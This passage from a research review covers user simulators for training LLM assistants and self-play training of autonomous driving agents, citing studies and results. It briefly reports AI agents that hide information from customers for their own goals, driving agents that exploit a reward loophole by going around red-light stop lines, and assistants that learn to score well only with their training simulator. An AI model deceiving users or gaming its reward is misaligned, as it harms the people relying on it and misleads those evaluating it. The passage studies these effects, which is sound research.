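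Yu and colleagues ran that test on three benchmarks. In Persuasion for Good, the assistant tries to persuade someone to donate to charity. τ²-bench simulates customer service, and CooperBench tests cooperation on programming tasks. Verbalized Sampling raised success on held-out tests by up to 9% compared with training on a single simulator, and Co-Training raised it by up to 14%. The assistants' own behaviour also stayed more varied.

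These are the largest gains, not averages. Verbalized Sampling leaves the simulator's weights unchanged, so its success supports the view that lack of variety was a cause of the failures. A study with people found gains similar to those with simulators, which is better evidence than a test on unseen simulators alone.

### Learning the user's side from real conversations

A simulator can also become more varied by imitating real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) explains that an ordinary assistant is a poor model of a user because its developers have trained it to write complete, well-organised messages, whereas people make vague requests and refine them as they go. Better assistants can even be worse at simulating users. Synthetic data may not solve this problem. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending about a month on synthetic data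 before deciding to collect responses from real users. Wu had earlier led the work on CollabLLM.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulator matters by training copies of one small assistant with four different simulators and keeping everything else the same. They prompted three of the simulators to role-play users: a basic one, one that began with a real user's opening message, and one with varied personas, such as an impatient user. They fine-tuned the fourth on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

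They then tested the assistants with simulators, with people, and on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. The win rates below are against the untrained assistant, in per cent, and the simulator scores are out of 100.

| Simulator used in training | Score with basic role-play | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
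|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-play after a real opening | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9 | Not tested |
| Role-play with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4 | 58.1 |

Training with the basic role-play simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both, with a win rate of 57.3% against the one trained with the basic simulator. WildBench may exaggerate the preferred assistant's lead, because the benchmark and the fine-tuned simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The study with people does not have this problem, because its 283 participants worked on new writing tasks.

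The advantage was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

Fine-tuned simulators became more useful for training as they got larger, but role-playing simulators did not. The assistant trained with the largest fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant on WildBench 75% of the time. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from a larger role-playing simulator. After four rounds of training, each of the two agents did better than the other with the simulator it had trained with, but that pattern was gone after eight rounds. The result is tentative because there was only one training run per simulator.

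Suh and colleagues' poor result for basic role-play seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator and did help people. In the CollabLLM study, participants worked with one assistant and then rated the document. Suh and colleagues showed participants two replies at every turn and continued from the one they chose, which may penalise questions whose benefit comes later. CollabLLM also used a larger assistant and scored its work against reference answers. Neither study shows which difference matters, so the poor result does not establish that role-play never works.

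### MIMESIS: a simulator that can be difficult

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, designed a simulator specifically for training agents. They started with a 9-billion-parameter model and trained it in three stages:

1. **Messages.** The model learned to predict the user's next message in real conversations.
2. **Reasons.** It then learned from conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. The simulator writes such thoughts privately before it answers.
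3. **Behaviour.** Reinforcement learning covered a range of simulation tasks, including 13 behaviours seen in real users. For example, users may hide what they will judge the answer by, keep changing their requirements or refuse to clarify. The reward depended on whether the simulator showed the behaviour naturally, at a suitable time and without contradicting the facts of the case.

An existing customer-service test shows why difficult users matter. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82% to 84% when leading general models played the user. With two untrained base models as the user, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. All the purpose-built simulators came closer to the real-user rate, though some were still off by up to 10 points.

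The researchers then froze MIMESIS and trained one agent with it as the user and another, in the same way, with GPT-5.5. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulators that neither had trained with, five of them general models and four purpose-built. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

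A further method used the simulator's private thoughts. After each conversation, another model read them and wrote a short note on how the agent could have improved a reply. A copy of the agent then scored the original reply with this note in view. Each word received a training weight between 0 and 1:

weight = σ(β × [log p(word, with the note) − log p(word, without it)])

Here σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the weight responds. Training reinforced words more strongly when they looked better given the note. The agent never saw these notes when it was in use. This weighting raised the average to 31.1, again improving results for all nine simulators.

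The agreement across such different simulators is good evidence that the agent learned more than MIMESIS's habits. But Phan and colleagues tested the trained agents only with simulators, and all nine may share weaknesses, such as too much patience, that a test with people would reveal.

Yu and colleagues' argument concerns a simulator whose behaviour has collapsed. MIMESIS was a single frozen simulator, but it learned to behave in many ways, so it does not contradict their argument, despite what their title may suggest. Comparing one varied simulator directly with a co-trained population would show whether the assistant also benefits from partners that keep changing.

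### Different answers about what matters

Developers also use simulated users to decide which features an assistant should have. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulations with an experiment on 290 people. In some conversations, a job candidate negotiated with an AI hiring agent. In others, an AI agent could hide information from a customer to serve its own goals. The researchers studied the user's extraversion and agreeableness, and varied the AI's adaptability, its expertise and whether it showed its reasoning.

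In the simulations, the user's personality and the AI's design affected the results to a similar degree. With real people, the AI's design mattered much more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. A company that relied on the simulations might adapt its assistant to different personalities when it would do better to make the assistant more open about its reasoning.

One possible reason is that a simulator exaggerates the behaviour it is told to show. Phan and colleagues note earlier evidence that written instructions can have this effect on models. A model told to be agreeable may be agreeable in every sentence, while an agreeable person may still hold out for more money in a salary negotiation. Results also differed between the two kinds of conversation, so the comparison does not support one general correction for simulated findings.

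### What a ranking needs

A simulator can be wrong about how well each assistant does and still rank them correctly. Write the score of assistant A with simulated users as

simulated score(A) = score with people(A) + error(A)

If a simulator misjudges every assistant's success rate by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. Suppose that with real people, an assistant that asks questions succeeds 70% of the time and one that guesses succeeds 60%. A simulator that provides every detail without being asked might reverse that ranking, raising the first to 80% and the second to 85%, because guessing is no longer risky.

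In Suh and colleagues' results, the basic simulator scored the assistant trained with it 20 points above the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two. The basic simulator also gave nearly the same score to the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, although people preferred that assistant. Tests with other simulators came closer to people's choices. Such tests cost little to run and can catch an assistant that has learned only to score well with the simulator it trained on, but agreement among simulators cannot replace a test with people.

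A ranking carries over to real users only if simulated users respond to changes in the assistant's behaviour as people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this using real conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. He gave each simulator the same conversation and compared its next message with the real user's. The figures show how often users who replied pushed back, for example by disputing what the assistant had said.

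| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The two Claude models played only about 200 of the conversations, so their figures are less precise. Luna pushed back mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant had just agreed with the belief Luna was supposed to hold. A developer who used Luna to test whether an assistant gives in to pressure would mostly be testing how the assistant responds to fact-checking. Opus reacted to disagreement much more as people do, but it pushed back far too often overall. Showing Luna real replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but did not make it react differently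 to challenges than to endorsements.

These results are limited because assistants do not challenge users at random and the labels for pushing back came from a language model. But they show why it is not enough for simulators to match real users on average. Real users were also slightly more likely to leave after a challenge, while simulators rarely left. A ranking based only on completed conversations could therefore favour an assistant that drives people away.

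The mix of simulated users matters too. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports that simulators fail to reproduce the diversity of real users, and that assistants trained with them do poorly with underrepresented users. An assistant that asks five questions might rank first with patient users and last with impatient ones, so its overall rank would depend on the proportion of each in the simulation.

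Common checks on simulators can miss such errors. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as by changing the user's goal or making the simulator approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected five or six of the ten problems, and a fourth detected none. All four missed a simulator told to favour one agent, although this bias changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own measures detected all ten problems, but they were designed with such failures in mind.

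They then compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people and agents made things such as web apps and games. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gave the ranking of agents that agreed best with a reference ranking. But another simulator, which Zhou and colleagues built from detailed profiles of the users, best reproduced both the general patterns of behaviour and each person's goals, constraints and manner.

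A simulator that ranks current assistants correctly may still misjudge a new one. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant, because the assistant may lead conversations into situations that the simulator's data do not cover. This is especially likely if the assistant was trained against the simulator, so its developers need to test it with people again after training.

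## Cars among human drivers

Unlike chatbot users, who have chosen to work with the system, drivers share the road with whoever is there and have not agreed to be partners. Their motives are mixed, as in the earlier example of two drivers at a junction.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

The most ambitious use of self-play for driving is Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the whole run. The training used no recordings of human driving.

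One network controlled every road user, from pedestrians to trucks. Each agent had to reach a series of points on a map, and PPO trained the network on a reward with nine parts:

R = R_goal + R_collision + R_off-road + R_comfort + R_lane + R_velocity + R_reverse + R_stop-line + R_timestep

Agents earn reward for reaching their goals, making progress and driving the right way in their lane. They lose reward for crashing, leaving the road, accelerating or braking harshly, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light and taking a long time.

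To get a variety of drivers, the researchers drew most of the weights at random for each agent. The penalty for a collision, for example, is

α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second, with α between 0 and 3

The most reckless agent loses 1 point for a crash at 10 metres per second, and the most careful one loses 4. Some agents run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each agent receives its own weights as input, but not the weights or destinations of others, so it has to be ready for both careful and reckless neighbours. Up to 5% of agents also sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The aim was to produce a defensive driver that stays safe without relying on others to cooperate.

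Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. It scored 93 out of 100 on the standard test routes of CARLA, which include hazards such as a pedestrian darting into the road. The other two benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use short scenes from recorded traffic. In Waymax the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users overlapping.

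No human driver ever reacted to the policy in these tests, so the paper's phrase "amidst human drivers" overstates what they tested. The recordings supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths of the other cars, but a standard formula for following the vehicle in front controlled their speed.

In another test, every car ran the policy with its weights set for safety, and the cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The cars' figure comes from self-play, however, and in several of the games above, high self-play scores have poorly predicted how well agents play with people.

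### Why driving is easier than Hanabi

Self-play still seems to transfer better to traffic than to Hanabi, where agents from separate runs scored 2.5 points together. One reason is that Gigaflow's designers supplied the most important driving conventions, whereas no rule of Hanabi fixes what a hint about blue should imply. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) points out that self-play agents have no reason of their own to prefer one side of the road. Gigaflow's map gives each lane a direction and its reward favours driving in that direction, so the policy could also handle nuPlan's scenes from places that drive on the left.

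A car's motion is also easier to interpret than a hint, because a car that slows down makes room whatever its driver intended. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, it turned if that car yielded and waited if it didn't.

Finally, a driver who is unsure can usually brake. Suppose two cars meet with no agreed priority, and each decides at random to go or wait. They make the same choice half the time, but if they can see this and choose again, the chance that they are still in conflict after n choices is

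(1/2)ⁿ

This falls to about 3% after five choices, which would take 1.5 seconds at the rate Gigaflow's agents act in training. The robots that swerve left or right get only one choice, so they crash half the time. The calculation assumes that both cars can stop in time and don't keep making the same choice.

The second assumption can fail. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run them on a real car. On some routes in the CARLA simulator, their car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time, but then neither gave way.

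Their policies scored only about 30 on the routes where Gigaflow scored 93. The networks were a tenth of the size and had far less training, so the gap is weak evidence about the limits of self-play. A test of priority at junctions is more informative. The researchers staged 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, both running the same policy. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once.

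The agents learned to settle who goes first without using the stop lines. This works when all the cars are driven by copies of the same agent, but a person on the main road expects the other car to wait and may not be ready to brake when it pulls out. The reward had no term for yielding at stop lines, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to define one.

The agents also exploited a gap in the reward for traffic lights. The reward penalised them for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only their own lane. In about 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

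### Adding half an hour of human driving

Another way to supply missing conventions is to penalise a policy for driving unlike people, much as piKL does in Diplomacy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky first trained a model by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. They then trained a policy π in self-play with the same kind of loss as the Hanabi proxies, in which the penalty grows with the policy's distance from the cloned model:

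D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) log [τ(a) / π(a)]

Here τ(a) is the probability that the cloned model gives to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose that in some situation people brake 80% of the time and drive on the other 20%. A policy that does each half the time has a D of 0.19, and one that brakes 20% of the time and drives on 80% has a D of 0.83.

The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, where a policy controlled one car and the others repeated their recorded movements. The penalty cut the share of cars that collided from 27.3% to 14.7%. It also raised the share that left the road from 7.0% to 9.3%, because the policy copied some of the cloned model's bad steering.

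These rates are far too high for a real road, but the simulator was slow and training was short. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with about 140 times as much practice. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The figures below are percentages of test scenes with replayed human drivers. At-fault collisions are those the tested car caused, which excludes being hit from behind by a replayed car.

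| Training | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Mainly imitation | 52 days | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

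Half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more than three hours brought no clear further gain. The remaining collisions were also milder. With self-play alone, 23% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% with the penalty.

The penalty again caused more cars to leave the road. It also lengthened the average trip from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds, which is partly an improvement because the unpenalised policy rushed to its goal and squeezed through narrow gaps. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the penalised policies still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

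A replayed driver can't respond to another car by braking, swerving or waving it through, so the test favours policies that always make room. A policy could pass by being so timid that real drivers would take advantage of it. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would apply on real roads. They also found that agents trained directly against replays collided with replayed drivers even less often, at rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, but did worse when paired with copies of themselves. This suggests that agents learn something from responsive partners that they don't learn from replays.

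It is uncertain, though, how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car in simulated traffic with training it alongside up to ten other vehicles that shared its policy. Sharing the policy had no consistent advantage across six evaluations, even with twice as many training updates.

Researchers also disagree about the penalty. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and steers its agents with a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation keeps a policy from exploring beyond the recorded driving. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no human data, and instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. The penalty seems the better choice for cars that must drive among people, because staged conflicts such as those in Tartu show how easily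 a hand-written reward can leave out a convention.

### Writing the norms down

A third option is to work out which norms people follow and build them into the agent. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with live human partners in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. In their on-screen game, a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing, and each player controls only their own speed. Both start with 50 points and lose points each time they change speed. The first to cross gains 50 points, but a collision leaves the car's player with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

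From 3,456 games between people, the researchers drew three principles that separated good games from bad ones:

- **Outcome predictability.** It becomes clear early on who will cross first.
- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other gives way, so they neither race nor both hold back.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first, as does the car, whose player loses less in a crash.

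They measured the first with the entropy of a model's forecast over three outcomes, namely pedestrian first, car first and collision:

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, h is 0.57.

The researchers wrote the principles into a prompt for a language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. In games with 24 new participants, the pair's total score was nearly four times as high as with a plain prompt, and 43% higher than pairs of people scored in the earlier experiment. It was only 12% higher than with a prompt that put avoiding collisions first, so caution alone accounts for more than four fifths of the gain over the plain prompt. The principles mostly helped the agent be careful without always giving way.

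A reinforcement learning version added rewards for predictable outcomes and complementary roles. Its estimated collision risk settled at about 5%, compared with 15% for an agent trained on the task score alone. But Yang and colleagues also doubled the weight on collision risk and rewarded the pair's joint score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norms. They tested this version only with other programs.

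The third principle also shows the danger of taking norms directly from how people behave. The prompt encouraged the car to be somewhat more assertive because the pedestrian had more to lose. People played that way, but few would want a real car to treat them like this at a crossing.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers put learned controllers in 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee, to dampen stop-and-go waves. These waves form when one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the slowdown travels back through the traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the experiment the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

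Suppose the traffic ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 metres per second and 20 seconds at 5. A car that holds a steady 10 metres per second gains 100 metres on that traffic during each slow spell, so it needs at least 100 metres of extra room before each one begins. It avoids braking from 15 to 5 metres per second, which would turn 150 kilojoules of a 1,500-kilogram car's kinetic energy into heat each time. The cars behind it can drive steadily too. But a 100-metre gap encourages other drivers to cut in.

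In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) explain how to train a cruise controller to save energy by smoothing out traffic waves. Building a realistic simulator of a whole motorway takes careful tuning, so they replayed recorded drives from Interstate 24 in a single-lane simulator. The controller observed the speed of the vehicle in front and the distance to it, along with information about traffic further ahead.

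Replaying recorded traffic is easier to justify here than in the collision tests. Drivers respond mainly to what is in front of them, so a recorded car that ignores the one behind it is fairly realistic. Using a single lane is a bigger simplification, since nobody can cut in, but the controllers still worked when the researchers added lane changes, and also when they removed the information about traffic further ahead.

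In simulated drives with many stop-and-go waves, fuel savings exceeded 15% when one car in 25 used the controller. Savings would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, which has fewer waves to smooth. The figure is not an estimate of what the hundred cars saved in Nashville. An effect on the road is much harder to measure, because traffic varies from day to day and nobody can rerun the same morning without the controllers.

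The cars were hardly a team the way the StarCraft units were. The title of the main report on the test describes the method as single-agent reinforcement learning. The inputs that Lichtlé and colleagues list don't include the planned actions of other controlled cars. Such cars can still help each other without a shared convention or messages, because each one smooths traffic for those behind it. The other drivers don't need to know that the controller exists either.

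That independence made the test much easier to attempt than a road test of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' Gigaflow policy would be. The Gigaflow policy steers as well as accelerates, has to handle every kind of junction, and had perfect or nearly perfect information about its surroundings in simulation. A cruise controller changes only the car's speed. Its goal is to use less fuel for the same journey, which engineers can measure and few drivers would dispute. The driver still steers and can brake at any moment, so the controller doesn't have to handle every situation.
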